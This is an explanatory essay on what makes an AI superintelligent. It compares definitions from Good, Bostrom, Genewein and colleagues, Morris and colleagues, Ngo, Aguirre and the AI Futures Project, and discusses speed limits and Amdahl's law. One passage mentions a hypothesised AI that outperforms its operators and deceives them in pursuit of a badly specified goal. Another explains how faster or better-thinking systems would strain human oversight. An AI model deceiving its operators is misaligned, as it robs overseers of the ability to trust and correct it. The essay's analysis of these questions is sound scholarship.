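# What makes an AI superintelligent: speed, depth, quality and collective knowledge

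## What the word superintelligence means

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence that far exceeds that of people across nearly all intellectual work, from mathematics and engineering to strategy and persuasion. In principle an enhanced human brain could qualify, but most people who use the word now mean artificial superintelligence, often shortened to ASI. A machine could exceed people by thinking as they do but faster, reasoning for longer without losing track, having better ideas, knowing more, or working as many copies at once. Which of these advantages a system has greatly affects what it can do and whether anyone can check it.

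Intelligence in this literature means performance on tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, starts from a measure that co-authors Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. The measure is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Nobody could run such a test, and the report uses it only as a rough guide. The measure usefully makes breadth part of intelligence, since a system that is brilliant at one task and useless at the rest gets a poor average. It does not explain what produces good performance, which is one reason critics still complain that the field has no settled idea of intelligence.

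A chess computer shows why breadth matters. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The University of Notre Dame's *Will computers ever become more intelligent than humans?* explains in simplified terms that the machine went through its possible moves, then the opponent's possible replies to each of them, and so on. Deep Blue could only play chess, while an ordinary person can play a variety of games, serve on a jury and plan for a retirement decades away, to use the examples in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*

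Researchers call a system like Deep Blue narrow AI: it handles one task or family of tasks, perhaps far better than any human, and cannot carry the skill over to anything else. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the word "savant" instead, and counts the pocket calculator as one. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. Superintelligence lies beyond AGI and has to keep its breadth. Genewein and colleagues therefore rule out AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, although both are superhuman at what they do. (Some writers set the bar higher still, above whole organisations of experts.)

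The AI systems of 2026 are hard to place in this scheme. Genewein and colleagues list feats such as moving a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafting patches for them. Yet they hold that current models, though superhuman in many respects, are still not general enough to count even as AGI. People in the field call this profile jagged, because it is far above the human level in some tasks and below it in others. Even several spectacular results do not make a system superintelligent if it still fails at things that most people can do.

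### From Good's machine to Bostrom's intellect

The definition has changed over sixty years, in ways that affect which machines would qualify. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) described a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's argument does not depend on the full definition, because a machine that surpassed every engineer at designing machines could start the same process even if it were bad at poetry.

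In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted wisdom and social skills among these fields, as well as creativity in science. Where Good wrote "all", Bostrom wrote "practically every", so a system could qualify even if humans were still better in one field. He also replaced Good's machine with an intellect, which could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and did not have to be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not regard them as intellects, and they are worse than a single brain at many things; the scientific community, for example, cannot hold a real-time conversation.

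Eleven years later, Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) kept the comparison with the best human brains and specified that intelligence covers a range of abilities, including social intuition and wisdom as well as book learning. Most later writers repeat the definition from his 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*. It covers anything that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest"; *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) uses it, for example. This definition no longer mentions the best brains, so it is unclear which humans a system has to beat.

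The book also words its definition a second way. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture hostile to the book, the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes a passage that requires intellects to outperform "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". This wording compares the system with more capable people but requires it to beat them in fewer domains. A system well above the typical person at nearly everything, but short of the best specialists, might meet the first definition but would not meet the second.

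All these definitions concern ability, but some newer ones also mention goals. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes ASI as a system that surpasses people in virtually all domains and can potentially set its own goals. Whether a very able system would have its own goals is a separate question, and a definition that assumes the answer makes the question harder to ask. None of the definitions implies unlimited power. Genewein and colleagues stress that an ASI would still face the limits that physics and the theory of computation place on every system.

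### Three forms, and what later writers added

Bostrom's book also divided superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

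Bostrom had already separated speed from quality in 1998, when he used the term "weak superintelligence" for a mind with roughly human abilities and a much higher speed. He later reserved "strong" for a mind that was functionally superior as well. The writer Vernor Vinge had illustrated the distinction with a dog's mind that runs very fast but is still a dog's mind. The collective form is new. It partly reverses the 1998 definition, which excluded groups, because a group can now qualify if it far outperforms every existing company and research community.

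*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, explains how Bostrom distinguishes the three forms of superintelligence. They differ in "direct reach", meaning the tasks that each is good at as it stands. They share the same "indirect reach", because a superintelligence of any one form could in time develop the technology for the other two. Wilks finds this odd. He argues that the enormous increase in processor speed over the decades did not by itself make AI any better, and that the improvement came from better theories and algorithms, along with greater capacity. He is right about the history, but Bostrom is describing a fast thinker that could spend a subjective century looking for those better theories, which a fast processor cannot do. The real dispute is whether a merely human quality of thought would find them, given long enough.

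The reading-group guide raises a different doubt, using the example of a baker who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Working as a group seems more like a way to achieve these improvements than a separate kind of improvement.

Later writers have added to the three, chiefly depth of thought and access to knowledge. Good had already considered access to knowledge. He estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime and that a machine of his day could store as many, but he thought the hard part would be recalling the right one. Genewein and colleagues list the advantages of digital over biological minds that grow with computing power. They divide processing speed into sequential computing, which they call depth, and parallel computing, which they call breadth, and add working memory, exact copying and the sharing of experience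 between copies. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, leaves the list open, saying that a superintelligence could outperform people in "generality, quality, speed, and/or other measures". The essay *the super is in the equipment not the intelligence* uses only two categories. It counts speed, memory, parallel copies and access to knowledge as better equipment, and contrasts them with a kind of thinking that people could not do even with unlimited time. There is no standard list, and the existing ones group the same abilities differently.

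### How a language model works

Most of the leading AI systems of 2026 are built around large language models. Unlike an ordinary program, which is a list of instructions, an AI system learns from data or experience, as Aguirre explains. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next.

The model works in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The patient has a high", "fever" might get 40 per cent and "temperature" 30. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, building the whole answer one token at a time.

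Each run of a model does a limited amount of computing, too little for a hard problem, so developers train models to write out their reasoning before they answer. In this text, the model tries an approach, records an intermediate result, finds a mistake and goes back. Each token becomes input for the next one, so later steps can use earlier results. Longer reasoning allows more steps but takes more time.

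A trained model is physically a file of numbers, and a company can load the same file onto thousands of machines. Each copy then works on its own task, with no information about the others unless someone connects them. Bostrom noted in 1998 that once one AI has mastered a field, others can copy its program or its network's numbers and skip the training. Genewein and colleagues point out that memory can be copied too, so a new copy starts with everything the original had experienced up to that moment. They suggest that a single ASI might consist of millions of such copies.

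An operator can make an AI faster by buying better chips, and run more copies of it by buying more chips. Attaching a larger library is also easy. Reasoning for longer only takes more time, although the reasoning isn't guaranteed to stay correct. There is no similarly direct way to increase the quality of the AI's thinking, and it isn't even clear what doubling it would mean.

### A research team with a hard problem

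Suppose that ten researchers have worked for five years on a bacterium that resists every known antibiotic. They want a drug that kills it.

Speed is how much thinking of a given kind a system does per unit of clock time. At sixty times their present pace, the team of ten would get through five years of thought in a month. They would have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. The bacteria would still need a night to grow, so the team would spend much of that month waiting.

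Depth is the length of the longest chain of steps, each depending on the last, that a system can complete correctly. The ten can trace a molecule's effects through perhaps thirty reactions in the body before an unnoticed error makes the rest wrong. A deeper team can trace them through three hundred, and at step 210 it finds a side effect that would have ruled out the drug. If the first team had only been faster, it would have reached its error sooner, unless it had spent the time it saved on rechecking.

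Quality is how good the thinking is when time, number of steps and knowledge are held equal. All ten assumed that the resistance arises inside the cell. A better team looks at the same data and wonders whether the slimy coating around the colony is keeping the drug out. That thought takes a minute and requires no fact the first team lacked.

Collective knowledge is what a system can draw on from humanity's recorded knowledge and from the experience of its own copies. A 1974 veterinary journal might describe a compound that dissolves such coatings, but in a language none of the ten team members can read. Other laboratories might have already tried forty of the candidates on the team's list and never published the failures. If the team could read the journal and had copies of themselves in those laboratories, they would start far ahead without being any cleverer.

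The team could also grow. Ten thousand researchers can test ten thousand compounds at once, which helps a lot when the work divides into parts but much less when one person has to hold the whole problem in mind. The researchers also have to keep each other informed. Such a group of lesser minds would be a collective superintelligence if its joint performance far exceeded that of every existing mind and organisation.

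In practice these changes overlap, and we could not tell from a finished drug which of them had produced it. One rough test is to ask what would let the original ten catch up. More years would make up for a lack of speed, and a translator and a good library would make up for a lack of knowledge. If they had fifty years, every journal and a thousand colleagues, and still never thought of the coating, the difference was in quality. Good proposed a similar test for chess programs, which involved shuffling the pieces on the back rank before the game so that the machine could not beat a grandmaster with a memorized opening trap.

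The distinctions also matter for oversight, in which people, or systems they trust, observe, check, correct and stop an AI's work. The director of a laboratory with ten ordinary researchers can read their notebooks, ask for their reasons, have someone repeat a doubtful experiment and halt a trial. If the ten worked sixty times faster, she could use the same methods but would have a sixtieth of the time. If there were ten thousand researchers, they would fill more notebooks than she could read. If the researchers were better thinkers, she might have all the time and staff she wanted and still be unable to tell whether their answer was right, or why.

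## Where human-level AI ends and superintelligence begins

Superintelligence is defined by comparison with people, so a definition should specify which people the system must beat, by how much, and on what share of tasks. Bostrom's 2014 definition gives "greatly" for the margin and "virtually all" for the share, but does not specify the people. CeSIA's *Intelligence*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, recommends using numbers instead, such as outperforming 75 per cent of skilled adults on 30 per cent of cognitive tasks. The chapter roughly estimates that the game-playing program AlphaZero outperforms everybody on about 0.01 per cent of cognitive tasks, and that the language model GPT-4 outperforms half of skilled adults on 15 to 20 per cent of them. For a superintelligence, both percentages would be 100, or nearly. These numbers are much clearer than "greatly", but they don't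 measure the margin, so a system that barely beats the best human at every task gets the same two numbers as one that is far better.

### Which people, and which tasks

The line can move a long way depending on which people AI is compared with. A machine that matched the median adult at surgery could not remove an appendix, while one that matched the median surgeon could work in a hospital. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, measures human-level AI against the average human, and *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult. Richard Ngo, in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), prefers experts. He argues that laypeople have so little experience of most tasks that beating "most humans" at coding or chess is not really well defined. Aguirre denies that there is a human level at all, because people differ so much in their ability at any given kind of mental work.

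*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes giving the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system above the sample's median on all ten faculties would match at least half of these people on each one. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. A sample of a few thousand adults might not include a single research mathematician, for example, so a system could get the top score in reasoning and still be worse at it than every mathematician in the country.

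The share of tasks is no easier to specify. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner complains that people read phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" in very different ways. The problem is worse because current systems have jagged abilities, as Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, so the share of tasks they pass depends heavily on who draws up the list. A model that is good at mathematics but bad at planning would look very general on a list with forty branches of mathematics and one entry for planning a family holiday.

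### Levels of AGI

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), by another Google DeepMind team, rates AI systems on performance, meaning how well they do a task compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks on which they perform that well. An "Emerging" system is equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system at least the 90th and an "Exceptional" system (originally called "Virtuoso") at least the 99th. Skilled adults are people who already have the skill in question, so for English writing only literate, fluent people count. A "Superhuman" system outperforms all humans.

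Every level has a narrow and a general version. Morris and colleagues rate Deep Blue as Exceptional and AlphaFold as Superhuman, but both as narrow. They reserve ASI for a system that is both Superhuman and general. They rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI because these were Competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most tasks.

A general system has to reach its level on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but probably not 100 per cent, since individual people are also better at some tasks than others. They leave the exact figure to future research, and leave open whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the ladder for making generality all or nothing and proposed five levels of breadth instead. The criticism seems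 fair, because a system that could do all office work but no science would not fit well under either "narrow" or "general".

A bigger difficulty for superintelligence is that percentiles stop at 100. A system that slightly outperforms every human is already at 100 per cent, and it stays there however much it improves. Morris and colleagues suggest that an ASI might also have skills no human has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. Percentiles can't measure these skills because there are no human scores to compare them with.

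### Ten years, tens of thousands of experts

Genewein and colleagues measure superintelligence against organisations. They set AGI much lower, at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with Competent AGI on the ladder, but the two do not quite match because Competent refers to the median skilled adult. The median human cannot program, for example, so an AI could match that level without programming as well as the median programmer.

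Genewein and colleagues count a system as ASI only if it exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. The standard is the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the entire human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best member or a team of ideal size. They chose this high standard so that they don't have to distinguish precisely between individuals and collectives, a distinction that is awkward to apply to software that runs as millions of copies.

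Under the report's more concrete bar, an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and culture of 2010. It should also need less time than they do, "say by a factor of 10 or more". Such a group is about as large as a specialised research field or a large corporation. A group of 30,000 experts would put in 300,000 person-years of work, and the ASI would have to do better within a year. These numbers are only illustrative, and the report's closing summary refers only to thousands of experts and a period of years.

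For the resistant bacterium, the ASI would be compared with 30,000 researchers instead of ten, and would need to find a better drug than theirs in a tenth of the time. The time limit is hard to apply, since a far better mind might still miss it while waiting for cultures to grow and patients to recover. The limit makes more sense if it covers only the time spent thinking.

The test has to limit the human experts to technology from a fixed date, because better tools and textbooks let people do more and would otherwise keep raising the human standard. In the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at any task by building their own ASI and giving it the task, so no system could ever qualify. Experts who start from 2010 have search engines and supercomputers but no large language models, and Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years would not be enough for them to build an ASI first. The drawback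 of a fixed date is that a system could pass the test and still add little to what people in 2026 can do with the AI they already have.

Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative that would deal with this. Under their "human obsolescence" definition, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. If 30,000 chemists joined the search for the drug and the result was no better, the system would pass. This bar is higher, perhaps much higher, because people who use AI might keep contributing something long after the AI had overtaken them. Genewein and colleagues rejected the definition because it invites a misunderstanding, though that is an objection to the name more than to the test. Even if people could add no thinking of their own, they would still be needed to use the ASI to produce things that people find worthwhile, so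 they would be far from obsolete.

### Aguirre's grades and Ngo's clock

Aguirre also compares superintelligence with humanity's combined expertise, but he sets a much higher bar for AGI. His table divides general-purpose AI into grades. "Human-competitive" systems perform at the average human level and sometimes above it. His examples, now dated, include OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. "Expert-competitive" systems do most tasks at expert level but with limited autonomy. "Full" AGI autonomously performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, and learns new ones efficiently. Superintelligence far surpasses human capabilities across all domains and outperforms collective human expertise.

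Aguirre's main text is slightly stricter than the table, since it requires full AGI to reach the level of the *top* experts. He points out that no human has this kind of intelligence, and suggests imagining the ten most competent people you know of combined into one person who also speaks a hundred languages and never tires. Genewein and colleagues set AGI at the level of an ordinary person, while Aguirre sets it at roughly the level of a group of geniuses, so a forecast that AGI will arrive in a certain year means little until we know which definition the forecaster is using.

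Ngo's definitions add a time limit for the human experts. A t-AGI is a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t to do the task. A one-second AGI would recognise objects in pictures and tell whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI would sit exams and give legal opinions, and a one-month AGI would write large software applications and make new scientific discoveries. A one-year AGI would beat the experts at basically everything, because people can almost always break longer projects into parts.

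Ngo adds group size to the definition for superhuman systems. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n humans working together for time t. "Any group" includes the best one, so the definition doesn't need to specify experts. Ngo usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outdo all of humanity working together for a year.

Ngo says in the discussion below his post that he is comparing what AIs can do in any amount of time with what humans can do in a limited time. A slow system could therefore qualify under his definition, whereas Genewein and colleagues would exclude it. Ngo also does not restrict the humans to the technology of a particular date. If the eight billion people may use AI, they could use a rival superintelligence, a problem that the 2010 rule solves.

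Some of Ngo's readers objected to using time as the measure. One pointed out that the physicist Edward Witten could answer many questions about string theory in one second, but only because of intuitions built up over years. Ngo replied that it would be unfair to pick questions that one expert happens to have been studying, and that the right comparison is with the months of research. Another reader noted that it takes more than a year to become a surgeon or to learn higher mathematics from scratch. An AI that could do every existing profession but could not learn a new one would leave some work for humans. This is a good reason to require that an AI be able to learn, an option that Morris and colleagues left open.

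### The lead over the best human

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) accompanies AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 about how AI might develop. It describes an ASI as a system "much better than the best human at every cognitive task", and defines "much" by requiring the ASI's lead over the best human professional to be twice that professional's lead over the median one. The required lead is therefore small in tasks where the best people are only slightly better than ordinary professionals, but very large in mathematics, where the best are far ahead of the rest.

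"Twice as much" can be explained in two ways that usually give different results. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat them as equivalent when they explain the phrase for a related milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher. Suppose the top researcher is eight times as good as the median one, a gap of three doublings. In the first explanation, the AI's lead over the top researcher is "2 doublings more" than that gap, so the AI is five doublings ahead, or 32 times as good as the top researcher. In the second, the AI's lead is twice that gap on a logarithmic scale, so the AI is six doublings ahead, or 64 times as good. The two explanations agree only if the top researcher is exactly four times as good as the median.

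The group behind the scenario later revised the definition. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces "every" cognitive task with "virtually all", and measures the gap in standard deviations, a unit of how widely people's abilities are spread. If s is a position on that scale, the condition is

s(ASI) − s(best human) = 2 × [s(best human) − s(median professional)].

If the best human is four standard deviations above the median, or about one person in thirty thousand, the ASI has to be twelve standard deviations above the median. On a normal curve, fewer than one person in 10³² would score that high. The score is still well defined in the model, which assumes unlimited samples of people from parallel Earths, but no observation of real people could tell us what someone at that level could do.

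The revision also redefines the median professional as the median we would get if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, had trained for the job. Otherwise the bar would depend on how many people enter a profession and how good they are. The model's concrete test for the share of tasks is whether the ASI, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States at the required level.

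Not every definition requires a superintelligence to outperform human experts. The commentator Alan Thompson, in *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, calls a machine superintelligent once it performs like an expert human in practically any field. The table compares what each definition requires.

| Definition | Better than which people | By how much | On what share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's 2014 book | Humans, not specified further | "Greatly" | Virtually all domains |
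| Thompson | An expert in the field | Equal is enough | Practically any field |
| Morris and colleagues | Every individual human | Any lead | Most cognitive tasks, exact share left open |
| Aguirre | Humanity's collective expertise | "Far" | All domains |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts with ten years and 2010 technology | Reliably better, in about a tenth of the time or less | Virtually all |
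| Ngo | All eight billion people working together for a year | Any lead | Most cognitive tasks, if the t-AGI condition carries over |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | The best professional | Twice the best professional's lead over the median | Every cognitive task |
| AI Futures Project | The best humans | The same, in standard deviations and with a redefined median | Virtually all |

### A system that equals every expert

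A hypothetical machine equals the best living expert in every field but exceeds none of them. Only one copy of it exists, and it works at a human pace.

Thompson would call the polymath superintelligent. It qualifies under Bostrom's 2014 wording if "humans" means people in general, because the best expert in a field greatly exceeds the typical person, but not if the comparison is with the best minds. Morris and colleagues would class it as Exceptional, one level below ASI, and a slight improvement at everything would move it up to ASI. The same improvement would make little difference under the AI Futures Project's definitions, which include a separate milestone for a machine at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the example with standard deviations, the polymath is at four standard deviations and needs to reach twelve.

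Aguirre would call such a system full AGI, provided that it works autonomously and learns well. Ngo would call it a one-year AGI, but with equal time it could only tie with the best individual and could not beat a group. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar system, one at expert level but not above. They say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI, but they decline to name it.

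A polymath that only matches the experts in each field can also surpass them on projects that combine fields. A vaccination campaign requires virology, logistics, law and persuasion, and nobody is the best at all four. The polymath would probably plan the campaign better than any individual could, though perhaps not better than a team of leading specialists. Whether it outperforms every human on most tasks therefore depends on whether the tasks are academic subjects or real projects.

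Running more copies of an AI could also change whether it counts as superintelligent. Fifty thousand AI polymaths, running at ten times human speed and coordinating as well as the human experts do, would come close to the ASI defined by Genewein and colleagues, which can itself consist of copies. The system could meet their definition by running on more chips, even if no copy had become a better thinker. It is much less clear that this would meet the AI Futures Project's definition, which requires a system "qualitatively" above the best human.

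The polymath fails most of these tests, but that may not matter much for safety. Morris and colleagues think that many of the most extreme risks are likely to emerge at the Exceptional level as well as at ASI. One of their examples is an AI that outperforms its operators on a broad range of tasks and deceives them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. Such an AI could do this without being better than the best expert in every field.

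### Yampolskiy's argument that AGI is already superintelligence

In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy would rank the polymath lowest of all. He holds that a machine limited to human domains and human ability is only human-level AI. He considers AGI far greater and equates it with superintelligence.

Yampolskiy defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. He argues that people fail this test because machines can learn things that no unaided human can. By 2020, narrow AI systems could extract passwords from the sound of typing and predict from images of the retina whether someone smoked. Yampolskiy also borrows a thought experiment from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which someone cuts a person's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random order. The scrambled signal contains the same information as before, but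 the brain would never learn to see as well with it, even if this happened in infancy. To show that a skill is beyond people, Yampolskiy suggests estimating how fast an average person could learn it and checking whether 120 years would be enough.

Yampolskiy's remaining premises are that an AGI could do everything any narrow AI can do, so it would be superhuman wherever some narrow AI already is, and that it could also achieve Bostrom's speed, collective and quality forms of superintelligence. He concludes that HLAI ≤ AGI = SAI, where HLAI is human-level AI and SAI is superintelligence. He adds that this settles the debate over how quickly AI would go from one to the other, because the jump is sudden by definition.

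Most of this follows from his threshold for AGI, which few people use. *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here* (Duraisamy, 2026) quotes a comment in *Nature*, which points out that we do not expect every physicist to match Einstein's insights and adds, "Human general intelligence does not require perfection; neither should AGI." If an AGI only has to match the median person, it could be worse than the experts in every field, and it would then plainly not be a superintelligence.

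The argument has weak points even if we accept the high bar. A machine that can learn everything has not necessarily learned it yet, and one that could run faster or copy itself may still run slowly as a single copy. The premise about people holds only for people without computers, since a doctor with the right software can also tell from a patient's retina whether they smoke. Yampolskiy correctly answers that a simple calculator would not help, but doctors have better tools, so the question is again which technology the humans may use.

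The claim about a sudden jump fails for a simpler reason. Using "AGI" to mean superintelligence only renames the gap between a median-level machine and a superintelligence as the gap between human-level AI and AGI, and engineers still have to close the same gap.

Doubt about human generality can also lead to conclusions other than Yampolskiy's. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) also ask whether humans are truly general, but conclude that AGI is a flawed concept and that AI should specialise.

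Yampolskiy is more convincing when he observes that machines do not reach human level at everything at once. Genewein and colleagues agree, and expect the first median-level AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already. Yampolskiy also argues that an AI does not have to be general to be dangerous, because being superior to humans in a few strategic domains is enough.

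## Speed: the same thinking in less time

Bostrom calls a machine a speed superintelligence if it reaches every answer before the experts do, even if it never has an idea that they would not eventually have had. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of someone's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book in which an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. To the emulation, a dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to fall. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

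Most of these figures hold up. At a 10,000-fold speedup, a four-hour afternoon becomes 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years without sleep, which is enough time to write a thesis that needs no experiments. The falling teacup example is a little exaggerated, since a one-metre fall takes less than half a second and would seem to last about 75 minutes.

### Delay, pace and total output

People may call a system fast because it answers promptly, thinks quickly or produces a lot. At a translation agency, the delay is how long a customer waits for the first page, the pace is how much one translator completes in a day, and the total output is what all five hundred translators complete together. Only the pace is speed in the strict sense. Hiring more translators raises the total output, but a poem that one person has to translate from beginning to end still takes just as long.

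A language model's pace is the number of tokens it writes per second within a single answer. The user's wait for the answer can be a poor guide to that pace. A model that writes 100 tokens a second and reasons for ten minutes before answering seems slow to the user, but in that time it has written 60,000 tokens, or about 45,000 words, the length of a short novel.

Greater total output can substitute for speed only when the work divides into parts that can be done at the same time. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) gives the example of adding up a long list of numbers. With enough processors, every pair can be added at once, then every pair of results, and so on, so a million numbers take about twenty rounds. The paths of three bodies that attract one another must be calculated step by step, however many processors are available, because each position depends on the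 one before. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, someone who thinks ten times faster finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner.

Reports of what AI has done often mix up how fast it worked with how much it produced. For example, AI moved a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks, but we can't tell from the time alone whether one system worked very fast or many worked side by side.

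Greater speed can also make new tasks possible. Sandberg notes that an airbag's control unit has 15 to 30 milliseconds from the start of a crash to decide whether to inflate the bag, and that a weather forecast is useless if it takes years to calculate. Once a system is fast enough for such a task, further speed may add little.

### Why computers do not think ten million times faster

Bostrom's book compares the components of brains and computers. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) repeats this figure. Signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than about 120 metres a second, while computer components can communicate at the speed of light, about two million times faster.

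A computer does not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person, because one processor cycle may do much less than one firing of a neuron. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, allows for this by supposing that a neural step takes a thousand transistor operations. A processor that performs a billion operations a second would then be ten thousand times faster than a neuron that fires a hundred times a second. Nobody knows how many operations a neural step really takes.

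The brain also makes up for slow parts by using billions of them at once. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a supercomputer benchmark to estimate how fast the brain moves information around internally. Its range of 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ steps a second put the brain level with the supercomputers of the time or up to ten times ahead. *machine learning futures 6* (2016) likewise judged that brains compute much more quickly than machines overall. Computers have improved a great deal since then, but these estimates show that the speed of a system's parts can be a poor guide to its overall performance.

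If a language model's chips run at 2 gigahertz and it writes 100 tokens a second, each token takes 20 million cycles. In that time the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory and do billions of calculations with them, and fetching is often the slower part.

### Words per minute and bits per second

A model's speed depends on its size, its chips and the number of users sharing them, so 100 tokens a second, or about 75 words, is just a round figure for illustration. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects human rates in bits per second, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. An advanced typist who types two words a second, at five characters a word, therefore produces about 10 bits a second. The table applies the same conversion to reading and to the model.

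| Activity | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing by an advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Listening to a clear presentation | 160 | 13 |
| Reading | About 340 to 540 | 28 to 45 |
| A model writing 100 tokens a second | 4,500 | 375 |

This model would write nearly forty times faster than the typist and about ten times faster than most people can read. Models read even faster than they write, and Genewein and colleagues note that current ones can ingest several books in seconds. Reading is faster because all the words already exist, so the model can process many of them in parallel, whereas it has to generate tokens one at a time when it writes.

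Zheng and Meister conclude that human behaviour in general runs at about 10 bits a second. Slow finger movements don't explain this rate, because taking in information can be about as slow. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder took in the cube's 65-bit arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. The figure of 10 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the rates for individual tasks range from about 5 for memorising binary digits to as much as 50 for recognising objects.

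The figure also leaves out most of what the brain does. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, it counts only what changes the outcome of a task, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder does not. The senses gather about a billion bits a second. A mathematician who thinks for an hour and then answers "no" has produced one bit, but her brain has processed far more than that. To compare thinking speeds fairly, we would have to time a person and a single copy of the machine on the same task and accept only answers of equal quality.

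### Amdahl's law

Even an exact figure for thinking speed would not tell us how much sooner a project would finish. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a job that can use them. The same reasoning applies to a faster mind. If p is the share of the original time that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets, the whole project speeds up by

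S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose the search for a drug against the resistant bacterium takes 100 weeks, with 90 weeks of thinking and 10 of waiting for cultures to grow. If the team thinks 50 times faster, the 90 weeks shrink to 1.8, but the 10 weeks remain. The project then takes 11.8 weeks, which is about 8.5 times faster. Even with infinitely fast thinking it would still take 10 weeks, so it can never run more than 10 times faster. If thinking were only half the work, a fiftyfold speedup would shorten the project from 100 weeks to 51.

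This limit applies only if the project follows its original plan. A fast team could spend a subjective month deciding which experiment is worth a night in the incubator, or find a way to run twenty experiments side by side. It might then have to wait only four weeks instead of ten.

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulates agents that make discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. Better agents waste fewer tests, but a test takes the same time for all of them. An agent that always picked the best available test finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were short, and in 902 when each test took a hundred times longer. The result assumes that no agent can shorten a test, which is reasonable for growing bacteria but less so when a simulation could replace the experiment. Luuk accepts that the time tests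 take gives much weaker protection in purely digital work, where an agent can try an idea and see the result almost at once.

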